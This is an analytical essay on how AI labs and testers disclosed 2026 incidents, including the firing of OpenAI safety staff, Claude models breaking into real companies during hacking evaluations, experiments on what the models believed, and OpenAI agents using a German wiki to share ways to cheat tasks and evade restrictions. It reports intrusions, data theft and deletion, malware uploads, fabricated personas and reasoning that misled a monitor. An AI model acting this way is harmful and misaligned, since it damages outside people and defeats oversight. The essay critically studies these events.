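Around the start of October, OpenAI dismissed three people who worked on safety. Two of them, Tomek Korbak and Mikita Balesni, had worked on the company's investigation of the Hugging Face incident, and Korbak had been METR's technical point of contact. The third, Jasmine Wang, was a program manager. *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (Forlini, 2026) gives both sides' accounts.

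OpenAI said on October 1 that the three safety researchers it had fired had mishandled sensitive information outside its established procedures. It told Fortune that it had found a pattern of misconduct, including several clear violations of its policies, and it did not link the dismissals to METR or Hugging Face. On October 9, after the three had published a letter, OpenAI called the matter a "breach of trust" and said the firings "were not about safety concerns or speaking out" (Chan, *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*, Associated Press, 2026). It added that it could not do its work without a high degree of trust.

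Korbak says OpenAI told him, in person and not in writing, that it was dismissing him because of how he had communicated with METR. "Talking to METR was my job," he wrote. Wang said she was told it was because she had opened an executive's email. She said OpenAI had given her access for recruiting work, and that she had asked the IT department to remove it when she no longer needed it, but the department never finished removing it. Balesni believes the company fired all three for putting safety ahead of its near-term interests. In their letter, they say he had taken care to remove sensitive details from material before sharing it, and they deny that any of them leaked concerns about OpenAI's Astra model to the news site The Information.

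The two sides contradict each other less than the headlines suggested. Korbak described the conduct that OpenAI objected to, while OpenAI denied a motive. Someone whose job is to talk to an auditor can still disclose something he had no permission to share, and a company may dismiss him for that without objecting to the audit. Employers also have ordinary legal reasons not to discuss individual cases in public. But OpenAI has not said which rule Korbak broke or what he told METR that he shouldn't have, so outsiders can't tell a justified dismissal from a reprisal. Wang's case may also differ from the other two.

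The uncertainty is a problem for the people still at OpenAI, whoever is right. Wang described the lesson as "raise concerns or work closely with outside safety groups, and you could be next". Even an employee who fully trusts the company could draw a similar conclusion, because nobody can be sure of obeying a rule the company hasn't identified. Outsiders have depended heavily on employees for information. Unnamed sources, not OpenAI, first told the public about the 2023 theft and how late the company recognized its own agents. The August investigators needed staff to explain how the company had put together the data they were reading.

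### Permission to talk

The three former employees feared that OpenAI would use their dismissal to end or narrow its work with METR. OpenAI did not end the work. On November 16, it announced in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* that METR and three other organizations would place staff inside the company. The assessments cover models and safeguards rather than a particular incident, but their terms indicate what OpenAI will currently accept.

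Sam Altman had promised "employee-like access" in September, after Anthropic made a similar pledge. Transluce, a nonprofit research lab and one of the four, said its access was "not comparable" to that. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* explains that the lab is allowed to disclose which access requests OpenAI refused, and that a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board will receive its findings unredacted. But Transluce cannot publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. The prototype behind most of the Hugging Face intrusion was such a model, so a similar rule would have kept much of the August report from being published.

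Under the terms for Apollo Research, another of the four, OpenAI keeps a list of staff whom Apollo may talk to. If anyone else gets in touch, Apollo has to involve OpenAI before a substantive conversation, according to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* that Apollo can publish what it learns from employees only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo may say so and explain how that limits its conclusions.

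Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety group Nightingale, told NPR that only two of the four organizations seemed able to talk to employees, and that none could read OpenAI's internal chat. She said employees "help you find your blind spots." OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for this kind of assessment, that assessors can ask to speak to people not on the list, and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time.

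The advantage of a written list over the arrangement Korbak worked under is that employees on it know the company has approved the conversation. It helps much less if an employee has noticed something the company would rather not discuss. That employee is unlikely to be on the list, and cannot talk substantively with Apollo's assessors without OpenAI finding out.

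## Anthropic's test incidents, first called a misconfiguration and then misalignment

OpenAI's announcement about Hugging Face prompted Anthropic to review transcripts of its own hacking tests for signs that Claude had reached the internet. The review began on July 23, 2026, two days after the announcement, and Anthropic halted all such tests that day because of what it found. By July 24 it had identified three organizations whose systems Claude had entered. On July 27 it notified Irregular, the supplier that had built the tests, and tried to notify the three organizations. It told the public on July 30 in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026).

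Anthropic had reviewed 141,006 test runs and found break-ins in six, four against the same organization. It had reached two of the three organizations, and neither had noticed an intruder. Later in the same post, it wrote more loosely that "the affected organizations had not detected the activity", although it was still trying to reach the third.

Anthropic chose the 141,006 runs because Claude could have reached the internet in them, but it did not report how often Claude actually did. Among the runs where Claude did, the share that ended in a break-in could be much higher than the overall rate of six in 141,006.

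### The three intrusions

All three tests were capture-the-flag exercises. Anthropic told Claude that it was in a simulation without internet access, but Claude could reach the internet. The instructions set no limits on where it could look for the flag.

The company harmed most happened to have almost the same name as the fictional target. In four runs, Claude Opus 4.7 failed to get the flag from its proper target, found the real company online and broke in. Anthropic reported in July that the model had taken credentials and gained access to "several hundred rows of production data", meaning data from a live service. In September it added that in the most aggressive run, the model had downloaded every user's email address, copied chat histories, changed records and deleted a user's account. The model recorded 433 users in its notes. Few readers of the July post would have realized that the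 rows probably represented people, or that the model had damaged the data as well as reading it.

Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package on PyPI, the public registry for Python programs. PyPI removed the package within an hour, but 15 outside systems had already installed it. Anthropic believes that all 15 belonged to security companies that routinely install new packages to inspect them. One of these systems leaked its credentials to the model, which used them to get into that company's live database. Mythos 5 had spent most of the run trying to open the accounts it needed. In July, Anthropic wrote that the model had tried "to obtain funds" to pay for a phone number. In September, it wrote that the model had tried to use payment processor credentials and had looked for cryptocurrency.

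The third model was an internal research prototype. Partway through its run, the test automatically shut down the machine the model was supposed to attack. The model then searched for its target elsewhere, scanned roughly 9,000 addresses and broke into one company's application, where it downloaded files. Much later it recognized the name of a real company, wrote that the company was out of scope, and stopped.

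### "Misunderstanding", "misconfiguration" and "believed"

In July, Anthropic attributed the open internet connection to a "misunderstanding between us and our evaluation partner" and a "misconfiguration". A misunderstanding suggests that the two companies had different ideas of what a setting should be. But Anthropic also wrote that neither company had known about the misconfiguration, which would mean that both had the same wrong idea and neither had checked it. Anthropic did not explain what the misunderstanding was, and by the end of August it had stopped using the word.

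To its credit, Anthropic listed steps both companies could have taken, including testing the internet connections beforehand, watching the runs live and reading the transcripts more thoroughly. It also wrote that, following the custom of blameless post-mortems, it was approaching the fixes "as if the responsibility were ours alone", a phrase that leaves open who was responsible.

Its explanation of the attacks depended mostly on what Claude had "believed". In Anthropic's July account, Claude held a "false belief" that everything it could reach belonged to the exercise, and it held that belief "arguably reasonably", because Anthropic had told it that there was no internet access. If that was why Claude attacked real companies, most of the blame belongs to the people who set up the test. Anthropic accordingly judged the incidents "closer to a harness and operational failure than a model alignment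 failure". (A harness is the software that runs a model and connects it to its tools.)

This explanation never fitted the worst case, which involved Opus 4.7. In all four of its runs, the model eventually wrote that the company's system was real and then carried on, though in two of them it reasoned that the company must be part of the exercise. The explanation fitted Mythos 5 better, but early in its run that model had written that uploading the package to the real internet would be "NOT okay", before persuading itself that it was in a simulation. Anthropic reported all this in July and added that a human in Mythos 5's position would probably have realized that the exercise had gone beyond a test. Anyone who read the July post closely therefore had good reason to doubt its conclusion.

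Most people don't read that far, and other accounts soon repeated the supposed belief as fact. Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026) reported that Mythos 5 had uploaded the package "believing it was part of a simulation". The next day, in *When AI doesn't know the target is real*, written for the security company Sophos, McKerchar drew the same lesson from Anthropic's incidents as from OpenAI's, which he had called "more of a containment story than an attacker story". His title is wrong about Opus 4.7, the model that did the most damage. The Washington Post kept to what had happened, opening its report (excerpted in the AI Incident Database) with the news that systems Anthropic was testing had "hacked into three outside companies undetected".

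Anthropic also compared itself with OpenAI. It commended OpenAI for publishing, then listed ways in which its own case was "quite different":

- OpenAI's models had exploited an unknown flaw to get out of their sandbox, while Claude had used a connection that was already open.
- Anthropic had found the incidents through a "proactive review".
- The failure was mainly operational.
- Its most recent model had stopped when it realized that the target was real.

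The models did get out in different ways, and later findings have not changed that. "Proactive" is generous, because Anthropic began looking only after OpenAI's announcement, and the transcripts had been in its files since as early as April. Anthropic also presented the victims' failure to notice as part of the contrast with OpenAI, but this was bad news for the victims, who would probably never have found out if Anthropic hadn't looked. Within six weeks, the other two points no longer held.

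### Two revisions and a fourth incident

Anthropic's account had already changed by August 31, when it published *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026). It now attributed the incidents to a failure of operational security and to two alignment problems: "motivated reasoning" and a willingness to do harm for the sake of a narrow task. It was still cautious, writing that the models "may have" read the evidence in a way that let them keep their original belief. It listed as an open question whether they had knowingly ignored signs that the situation was real.

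In the same post, Anthropic wrote that its "internal security posture was not a contributing factor to the July 30 incidents" because they took place in a supplier's environment. Further down, it conceded that a company-wide security drive begun in April had missed evaluations, "and third-party evaluations above all". Both statements are true if "internal security posture" covers only the protection of Anthropic's own systems. But someone who read only the first would think that Anthropic's security work had no bearing on the incidents.

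Anthropic also gave its outside testers new rules, including one to phrase limits as instructions, such as "You should not access the internet", rather than as claims, such as "You do not have internet access". The change is sensible because an instruction still applies when somebody gets a setting wrong. In the test incidents, the false claim gave the models a reason to doubt any evidence that they had internet access.

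Anthropic published the full revision on September 9 in *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), which disclosed a fourth incident, from January. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 had accidentally made its target unreachable and tried to end the exercise. It couldn't, because Anthropic had misconfigured the command for giving up, and it tried seven more times during the run. Between attempts, it broke into an outside organization's machine, took more credentials and read one person's personal information.

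Anthropic had missed this incident in July because its quick automated search overlooked a batch of transcripts in which the model also had internet access. It found the batch in August while gathering material for METR, then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts, including many unrelated to hacking. An automated scan for signs of internet access picked out 9.2 million of them, which Claude then reviewed. This search found the same four incidents and "no other cases of similar or worse severity". Like OpenAI's statement about the "severity or scale" of other incidents, that wording does not rule out milder cases.

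Stan (2026), in *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models*, got the order of events wrong, because Anthropic had already found all four incidents when it began the larger scan. Her headline for The Next Web also said that the models had "reached the open internet", which understates what they did. SecurityWeek's *Widened Scan Turns Up Fourth Rogue Claude Cyber Incident* described the sequence more accurately, but "rogue" poorly describes a model that tried to quit eight times.

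In the September post, Anthropic replaced "motivated reasoning" with "biased reasoning", which it defined as interpreting evidence selectively, in ways that favor justifying the model's own actions. The new term is more cautious, because "motivated" suggests that the model had a reason for fooling itself, and Anthropic found no evidence that Mythos 5 was explicitly aware of misleading anyone. The other fault, now called recklessness, was a tendency to keep trying to solve the task even when this could cause harm.

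Anthropic also withdrew its July claims about Claude's beliefs, writing that it should not have made them so strongly "based solely on what Claude said it believed". Anthropic was unusually well placed to avoid this mistake, because its own researchers have published evidence that a model's chain of thought can leave out what drives its behavior.

### Evidence for what a model believed

Anthropic changed its mind mainly because of resampling experiments, in which researchers cut a transcript off at some point and let the model continue from there many times. They can also edit what the model sees just before the cut and compare what it does. If a model attacks because it thinks the target is fake, signs that the target is real should make it attack less often.

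Anthropic tried this just before Mythos 5 committed to uploading its package. With the transcript unchanged, the model wrote in about 11% of reruns that the target might be real. When the researchers added signs of a real system, this rose to 88%. But the model went ahead in roughly 45% of reruns with or without these signs.

One could object that "this might be real" falls well short of a belief, and a further experiment supports this. When the researchers added a single line stating that the model was dealing with a live machine on the public internet, Mythos 5 stopped uploading the package by its original route in every rerun, though in 22% of them it looked for a simulated way to do the same thing. So the model's beliefs did affect its behavior, but only once the evidence left no room for doubt. The most natural reading is that Mythos 5 was willing to take a considerable risk of harming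 real people, which is reckless in the ordinary sense even if the model didn't secretly know the truth. The introduction to Anthropic's post described the model's actions as "consistent with the model knowing this", which is correct, but they are also consistent with its not knowing.

Other experiments tested whether Mythos 5 had read the evidence fairly. The researchers showed fresh copies of the model each piece of output from the incident separately, without the history. The copies judged 79% of the pieces to be signs of a real system. During the incident, Mythos 5 had clearly identified the system as real at only 1% of its steps. At 72% it described what it saw as part of the simulation, and at 27% it did not address the question. The model could evidently recognize the real internet, but something about the lengthy run kept it from doing so.

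A kind of momentum may partly explain this. The model stopped 90% of the time when the researchers inserted a reminder to stay within the exercise immediately before its next step, but only 40% of the time when they inserted the reminder three steps earlier.

The researchers also interrupted the transcript to question the model. Mythos 5 was most likely to admit possible harm shortly after it had settled on its plan, and much less likely later. It admitted possible harm in 27% of its answers when the researchers presented the question as a private note that no operator would read, and in 13% otherwise. When they asked why it was continuing after it had admitted possible harm, it retracted the admission 56% of the time and stopped or scaled down its actions 7% of the time. Some of its answers contradicted each other, so they can't all be honest reports of a belief.

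Anthropic then used interpretability tools, which attempt to translate the model's internal activity into words. The model had referred to its surroundings as simulated at 234 steps, and at 44 of these the tools picked up a signal that the surroundings were real. The company treats this as weak evidence because such tools can produce false descriptions.

Mythos 5's chain of thought would also have misled one of Anthropic's automated monitors. The monitor flagged about 1% of the model's actions when it could see the reasoning, and about half when the researchers showed it only the actions. Anthropic's staff had made much the same mistake in July when they accepted the model's explanation of itself.

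The other two models responded to different things. Opus 4.7 already accepted that its target was real, so adding proof that the company had existed for years made little difference. It took some action against the company in 69% of unedited reruns and 67% of edited ones. When the researchers instead added a notice that access was not permitted, the figure fell to 23%, and nearly all of those actions were limited to reading. An outright prohibition reduced it to zero. Opus 4.7's behavior depended on its belief that it had permission. It had no grounds for this belief, and when the researchers asked who had authorized the attack on a real company's system, it conceded every time that nobody had.

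The prototype's decision to stop, which Anthropic had praised in July as the behavior "we most want to see", turned out to be mostly luck. When Anthropic replayed the run from the point where the model recognized a real company, the model backed off within ten steps in only 5.5% of reruns. It might have stopped later in many of the other reruns, but Anthropic doesn't know.

A different experiment with the prototype supports the July explanation. The researchers changed the instructions so that the model could give up without penalty if the test broke down. It then quit every time, within four steps of discovering that its target was gone. So a working way to quit would probably have prevented this intrusion, and very likely the fourth as well, since the early version of Opus 4.6 was looking for one.

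Anthropic states most of the limits of these experiments. The edited transcripts can't fully reproduce the original tests. Each rerun begins with a history of misbehavior, which may lead the model to continue it. Language models did most of the grading, and people could check only some of it. Anthropic says it still trusts written reasoning and answers to questions more than resampling, because researchers have more experience interpreting them. This is a little awkward, since resampling showed that the written reasoning was unreliable. Anthropic's researchers also disagreed about what it means for a model to hold a belief.

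### Thirty percent against eighty

Anthropic then tested whether its newer models would do the same, using a simulated exercise that the model could solve only by going outside the stated limits. Another AI system simulated the environment and tried to draw out bad behavior. Across 150 runs, Mythos 5 took at least one severely harmful action, such as faking an identity, planting malicious software or breaking into an outsider's system, 82% of the time. The figure was 31% for Claude Opus 5 and 33% for Claude Mythos 5.1. A separate simulation of ordinary programming work measured how often models tried to escape their sandbox.

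| Model, roughly from older to newer | Runs with a severely harmful action | Runs with an attempt to leave the sandbox |
|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6 | 21% | 56% |
| Sonnet 4.6 | 27% | 70% |
| Opus 4.7 | 22% | 48% |
| Opus 4.8 | 39% | 35% |
| Mythos 5 | 82% | 59% |
| Sonnet 5 | 12% | 26% |
| Opus 5 | 31% | 15% |
| Mythos 5.1 | 33% | 0% |

Anthropic's summary cites the fall from about 80 percent for Mythos 5 to about 30 percent for the newest two models. That is a real improvement, but Mythos 5 did unusually badly in this exercise. Of the four models before it, three scored between 21 and 27 percent, and only Opus 4.8, at 39 percent, did worse than the newest two. The trend in attempts to leave the sandbox is more encouraging. Anthropic wrote that Mythos 5 was the most likely to try, although its own chart shows a higher rate for Sonnet 4.6.

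Anthropic warns against using these tests to rank its models precisely. It adds that the percentages are probably higher than a fixed test would produce, and that nobody knows how often such conditions arise in real work. Its most important caveat is that the newer models did harm only after writing that their surroundings were fake, and in this case they were right. It is hard to blame a model for a correct conclusion, but Anthropic is concerned that the models then treated harmful actions as acceptable.

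A separate investigation makes such behavior harder to excuse. Mythos 5 had also acted against real people in tests by the AI Security Institute, a British government body, whose researchers then studied the model in simulations. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) found that the model often attacked even in situations where, when asked directly, it said that an attack would harm real people. They found similar results in other companies' models. They recommend that testers treat harmful behavior as important evidence of misalignment even when the model has written that it is in a simulation.

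Anthropic and the institute agree that Mythos 5 was the most aggressive model they tested. According to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026), they disagree about whether newer models behave better because of improved training or because they can tell they are being tested. If awareness of the test explains much of the improvement, the drop from 80 to 30 percent is weaker evidence of how the newer models would behave on the real internet.

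### Was "misconfiguration" false?

The word "misconfiguration" was accurate, since someone had left internet access open. Anthropic still believes that none of the four incidents would have happened without that access. The experiments with the prototype and the repeated attempts to quit in January suggest that the design of the tests mattered in other ways too. Unlike OpenAI's agents, the models also had no written limits to break.

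A "misconfiguration" explains how the models could reach real companies, but not why they attacked them or why three of the four never stopped on their own. In July, Anthropic explained this behavior with a belief for which its only evidence was the models' own statements, and wrongly concluded that alignment was the lesser problem. For Mythos 5, that conclusion relied on evidence that was later discredited, and for Opus 4.7, it contradicted what Anthropic itself had reported.

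"Misalignment" is also incomplete, because it places the fault in the model without explaining how it got there. Anthropic found no single cause for Mythos 5's biased reasoning, but it disclosed a decision that had probably contributed. It had trained two versions of the model, one of which practiced on tasks meant to teach it limits, including impossible tasks that rewarded only an honest admission of failure. Anthropic suspected that this practice made the model lazy, and its employees found the other version much more usable. The company released that other version, although it had done slightly worse on alignment tests. Anthropic is now "reasonably confident" that leaving out the practice was a mistake.

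This admission is franker than anything in the July post, and it appears deep inside a very long document. It also doesn't fit easily under either label. "A misconfiguration inside a third-party evaluation environment" directs attention to a supplier and "misaligned behavior" directs it to Claude, but neither of them chose between the two versions.

### What haste can excuse

Anthropic attributed its July mistake to its wish to disclose quickly. Speed mattered because one company's credentials had been stolen and another's users had lost data, and neither company knew. Anthropic sent the first notifications three days after identifying the incidents, and waiting longer for a better explanation of Claude's reasoning would have been hard to defend.

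Anthropic's haste is a good excuse for missing the fourth incident, because searching 481 million transcripts takes time and the three organizations already identified could not reasonably have waited for it. But the oversight hurt the organization that Claude had entered in January, which heard nothing from Anthropic for at least six months.

The need to publish quickly only partly excuses Anthropic's first description of the failure as a misconfiguration. The victims needed to know what the models had taken and changed, and whether the failure was "closer to" one category than another made no practical difference to them. Anthropic could have published on the same day and written that it did not yet know why the models had carried on. It did say that the post reflected its current understanding, and it hedged the suggestion that more advanced models behave better. It had some reason to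 offer an explanation, since silence about motives would have encouraged stories about an AI trying to escape. But it could have answered those stories by reporting that the transcripts contained no sign of a goal beyond the exercise. It did report this, and its later work supported the finding.

In its July post, Anthropic chose the explanation that suited it best, misconfiguration, and compared itself favorably with a competitor. It may have been sincere, but a company writing in a hurry about its own product should be most suspicious of the explanation it would prefer. Anthropic corrected the explanation within six weeks and said plainly that it had been wrong. It corrected its September post a day after publication, acknowledging that it had misstated how long the malicious package was online and how many systems the prototype had entered, both of which the July post had stated correctly.

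### Promises of regular publication and outside review

In September, Anthropic promised "a regular process" for publishing what it learns about its models' behavior, with "clear criteria for what we report and when we report it". Until then it had mostly reported such findings in system cards, the documents that accompany a new model. The September post did not set out the criteria or a schedule. Without criteria, outsiders can't interpret a company's silence. Before July 30, they couldn't have known whether Anthropic had no incidents to report, had not looked for any, or had decided that what it found was too minor. The promise covers model behavior and alignment, so it may not extend to an ordinary leak, such as the one that exposed Claude Code's source code in March.

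Anthropic has kept a narrower promise, made in September, to assess the British incident as well. On October 23 it published *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the same day the institute published its own findings.

The independent check on the four incidents is less far along. Anthropic was "in dialogue" with METR in July and had signed an agreement by September 9. The terms are broader on paper than those OpenAI offered METR for the Hugging Face investigation. METR may read transcripts from outside the period of the incidents, and Anthropic's employees may share confidential information with it. The agreement was initially for eight weeks, and Anthropic said it intended to give METR as much time as it needed. Eight weeks from the announcement was early November, but METR does not appear to have published any findings on the incidents by early December.

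Another METR publication, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), was based only on an internal company document. Anthropic could have vetoed the review or removed any part of it, but did neither. In October, Anthropic gave METR's researchers access to its internal systems much like an employee's, according to *Anthropic Grants AI Safety Evaluator METR Employee-Level System Access* (Abdullahi, 2026).

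Greater access for METR has not always led to more public detail. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examines how much AI is speeding up the company's research. Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying that the details could help other AI developers. METR could still disclose the removals and publish its main conclusions. The same reason would hardly justify removing a record of what Claude did to an outside company, but it could apply to details of how Anthropic trained Mythos 5. Anthropic's September post does not say what it may remove from METR's report on the incidents.

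## Incidents that came out late or in part: Irregular, Meta, Google and others

Irregular, the supplier that built Anthropic's tests, also worked for other labs. Between August 4 and September 18, 2026, OpenAI, Meta and Google each acknowledged that their models had also broken into real organizations during Irregular's tests. Two other cases became public in those weeks. The AI Security Institute (AISI), the British government body that tests models, reported one from its own work, and outside researchers found OpenAI's agents writing to one another on a German wiki.

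| Case | When it happened | How the public learned | What remained unclear |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI model in an Irregular test | By July 29 | August 4, from OpenAI | The date and the victim's name |
| Meta model in an Irregular test | By late July | August 5, from Meta | Which model it was |
| Google's Gemini in Irregular tests | May | September 18, from Google, after a press report | When the three companies found out |
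| Mythos 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol at AISI | July 25–28 | August 4, from AISI | Whether the models knew they were dealing with real people |
| OpenAI agents on a German wiki | May and June | September 4, from researchers and Reuters | Exactly when OpenAI found out |

### Four labs and one supplier

Irregular, an Israeli company, has raised $80 million, according to TechRepublic's *AI Security Test Targeted Real Companies After a Naming Error*. Labs hire it to check unreleased models for security risks, usually within two or three days. In the test behind most of these cases, the model had to help a malicious employee of a medium-sized company get into a database. Irregular invented a name for the company and didn't notice that it matched a real web address. The instructions included the simulated target's location, but the model could also reach the internet, and in a handful of runs it attacked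 the real site.

Anthropic told Irregular about its incidents on July 27. Irregular told OpenAI two days later, according to OpenAI (2026), and has said it notified all the "relevant labs" in late July. So the labs learned of the problem within days of one another, but some took much longer than others to tell the public.

OpenAI took six days to disclose its incident. It wrote that a "testing-environment misconfiguration" had let its model reach the internet, where the model broke into a website and used credentials it found there. It also said Irregular had told it about "related incidents involving other labs". Anthropic was the only other lab that had disclosed an incident by then, so the plural "labs" suggested that at least one more was involved.

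Meta confirmed its case the next day. Its model had exploited a weakness in another company's service "in a manner similar to previously reported instances with other companies", according to Reuters' *Meta AI Model Hacks Another Company During Testing* (2026). Readers had to infer the details from competitors' disclosures, which ranged from OpenAI's sandbox escape to the open internet connection in Anthropic's tests. Meta's model had also used an open connection, but ABC News' *Meta says its AI model hacked another company* (2026) reported that it had "accessed the internet on its own". The AI Incident Database notes reports that the model was Muse Spark 1.1, which Meta had not confirmed.

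Google took about seven weeks to speak publicly, and did so only after the Wall Street Journal had reported the story. Gemini had entered three companies' systems in May, once by guessing passwords and twice with credentials it found in a public repository (Sabin, 2026, *Google is the latest AI lab with a security testing mishap*). Heather Adkins, Google's vice president of security engineering, said that Google had "ensured the three entities were made aware", which does not specify when they were told. Gemini reportedly retrieved no information (Kerns, 2026, *Gemini hacked multiple companies in cybersecurity test gone awry*).

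Google also said the incidents did no damage and were not a case of misalignment, according to Xinhua's *Google's Gemini hacks 3 real companies in security test* (2026). It said Gemini had mistaken the three sites for part of the test and stopped when it realized they belonged to real companies. If so, Gemini behaved far better than Claude Opus 4.7. But Anthropic's research prototype had stopped too, and reruns showed that this was mostly luck. Google's quoted statements include no comparable evidence about Gemini.

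Some headlines made it sound as if the models in these cases had broken out of a closed environment. Moon (2026) used "escaped" in the title *Google Gemini also escaped its testing environment and hacked three companies*, although the model had an open connection. CyberScoop's *Irregular says ‘human oversight’ responsible for AI sandbox escape incidents* made the same mistake, although its first paragraph explained that Irregular had provided the internet access by accident.

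The access may not have been an accident. A source told Axios in *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026) that the sandboxes had internet access to make the tests realistic, and that the companies "hadn't fully aligned" on procedures. That would explain the "misunderstanding" Anthropic mentioned in July. OpenAI, however, wrote that the tests were meant to be cut off from the internet, which would mean somebody at Irregular got a setting wrong. If the source is right, the labs share the blame because they hadn't established how the tests they were buying would be run.

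### "The exact same evaluation-environment issue"

On August 7, a reporter asked Irregular whether Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta were the only customers affected. A spokesperson said the investigation was ongoing and the company could not "go into further details" (Martin, 2026, *Irregular, firm behind AI hacking incidents, won't say if there were more*). The spokesperson called the three labs' cases "the exact same evaluation-environment issue" and said there were "no current open issues", but would not say whether "issues" meant wrong settings or undisclosed break-ins.

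If Irregular notified every relevant lab in late July, it presumably knew about Google when it declined to comment. The refusal was not a false statement, and the reporter at least learned that the question was open. *Addressing Recent Incidents*, the post-mortem that Irregular published a week later, was more misleading. Its summary states that the company had waited for public comments "from all relevant customers", but Google did not comment for another five weeks. Further down, Irregular wrote, accurately, that the timing allowed "some of the relevant parties" to finish their disclosures. Anyone who relied on the summary would have concluded that only three labs were involved.

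The post also gave no total number of incidents. Irregular wrote that the labs' disclosures all concerned one underlying issue and were "not materially separate incidents". Alan Woodward, a computer scientist at the University of Surrey, objected that "a shared root cause is not the same thing as a single incident", as quoted in The Record's *Irregular faces criticism over ‘spin’ in AI hacking postmortem*. He is right, because even if one fix removes the cause, everyone affected still has to be told. Irregular reported that such cases occurred in fewer than 1 in 10,000 advanced simulations, but readers can't turn that rate into a count without the number of simulations.

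Irregular wrote that it had no evidence of "a customer's systems being breached". Its customers are the labs, and nobody had suggested that the models broke into them. Woodward thought the sentence was probably true as intended but could mislead because of its placement. OpenAI's 2025 notice about Mixpanel had the same weakness.

Some of the criticism went too far. Irregular wrote that it had "ensured that the affected parties were notified", although The Record reported that the post did not say whether Irregular's victims had been told. The later reference to "many different recent incidents by multiple organizations" could easily include AISI's tests and the Hugging Face intrusion, in which Irregular had no part, so it need not contradict the earlier mention of a single issue, though Woodward thought it did.

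### Who should speak when the supplier is the common cause

The labs' own figures for Irregular's tests add up to eight victims: three for Anthropic, three for Google, and one each for OpenAI and Meta. The true number is probably smaller, because Irregular wrote that models from several customers had attacked the same real site. The owner of that site would have needed a complete account of what the models had done to its systems, and only Irregular could write one, because each lab could describe only its own model's part.

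Irregular had reasons to let its customers speak first. It was testing unreleased models, probably under confidentiality agreements, and a lab should normally be the one to explain what its model did. Even giving the number of customers would have helped identify them, because so few companies train frontier models. If Irregular had said "four customers" in mid-August, reporters would have gone to ask Google.

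But the usual reason for delay, that a flaw is still unfixed, didn't apply. Irregular wrote that it had resolved the issue before Anthropic's announcement on July 30. After that, withholding the number of customers protected the customers' reputations but didn't make anyone's computers safer.

The GDPR offers a partial model. A supplier that handles personal data for another organization must tell that organization about a breach, and the organization then notifies the regulator. Irregular appears to have told its customers promptly. The arrangement fails when one customer says nothing, since the supplier has no duty to tell anyone else and the other customers may not know. A contract could solve this by letting the supplier publish the number of affected customers and victims after a fixed period, even if some customers have said nothing. It should also make one party responsible for telling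 each victim.

The labs have not publicly asked for such terms. The practices Anthropic set for its outside testers in August do not require a tester to inform victims or its other customers. OpenAI promised on August 4 to establish "clearer incident-notification and escalation processes" with its testers, but did not say whether these would include notifying the public.

### What a government tester published

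AISI disclosed its incident on the same day as OpenAI and in far more detail. On July 28, its security staff noticed unusual data leaving a test system and stopped all the runs within about an hour. A week later, AISI's *Incident Report* gave the dates, named the models and explained its counting method. AISI had run one hacking challenge 122 times with seven models. In 10 of those runs, agents took 19 unsanctioned actions on the real internet, 17 of them by Claude Mythos 5 and two by GPT-5.6 Sol.

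In the most serious case, Mythos 5 tried to get malicious code into a public software project and invented several people to press for its approval. A human maintainer rejected the code. AISI reported finding no resulting real-world harm, though some actions had a "limited real-world effect".

The institute was unusually direct about its own role. It had deliberately given the agents internet access and switched off the developers' safety filters, so it said "this was not a case of a model escaping". It admitted that it had not told the agents how they could use the internet, and that errors in some of the instructions made the challenge look unsolvable by permitted means. It also said it should have reconsidered open internet access sooner as models improved.

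AISI had less to lose than the labs, since it is a government body that doesn't sell models, and 17 of the 19 actions came from a company's product. But it had been careless with real people's time and trust, and it could have mentioned that only in a technical appendix. Its report is the best evidence that a tester can publish dates, numbers and its own mistakes within a week. AISI did not wait for the labs to finish their own investigations, and told OpenAI only on August 3, one day before publication.

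### The wiki that OpenAI had not mentioned

On September 4, Reuters reported that OpenAI agents had taken over a German-language wiki for programmers in May and used it as a message board. Two outside researchers, Sydney Von Arx of Nightingale and Cormac Slade Byrd, found more than 15,000 edits in which agents shared ways to cheat on tasks and avoid OpenAI's restrictions. OpenAI officials had known for weeks and kept the matter quiet, according to two people quoted in Reuters' *OpenAI agents hijacked German website in previously undisclosed AI breakout this spring* (2026).

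The researchers inferred the link to OpenAI. About half the accounts had names that suggested the company, much of the traffic came from a cloud service it sometimes uses, and OpenAI employees visited the site repeatedly afterwards. An agent can call itself anything, so the names are weak evidence, but the visits and Reuters' sources make the case for the link fairly strong.

OpenAI replied that it could not respond to the report because Reuters and the researchers had refused to share it in advance. That is a fair complaint, but OpenAI could have disclosed what it already knew without seeing the report. It also said the activity was unrelated to Hugging Face and so would not have belonged in its August account of that intrusion. This explains why the August account left out the wiki, but not why OpenAI had published nothing else about it. Four people told Reuters that some staff, including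 legal advisers, had resisted a wider investigation. OpenAI said that claims about its legal team were false.

"Hijacked" is a strong word for what happened, because the public can edit the wiki and the agents may not have had to break into anything. But they filled the site with their own messages, and when its moderator began deleting pages in June, they made backups. The Next Web's summary of Stanciuc (2026), *OpenAI agents hijacked a German wiki for two months, researchers say*, described the edits as "undetected until late August", but the moderator had evidently detected them in June, without any way of knowing whose they were.

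### Tens of thousands of what?

On September 26, Axios reported in a headline that OpenAI, Anthropic and security researchers were investigating "tens of thousands of security incidents". The article's first sentence used a much looser standard, describing the incidents as cases where models "took steps that outside evaluators would consider problematic". According to Axios' unnamed sources, the count included both successful and failed attempts, and some of the tests were designed to provoke bad behavior. Most of the cases were not known to have caused real-world harm.

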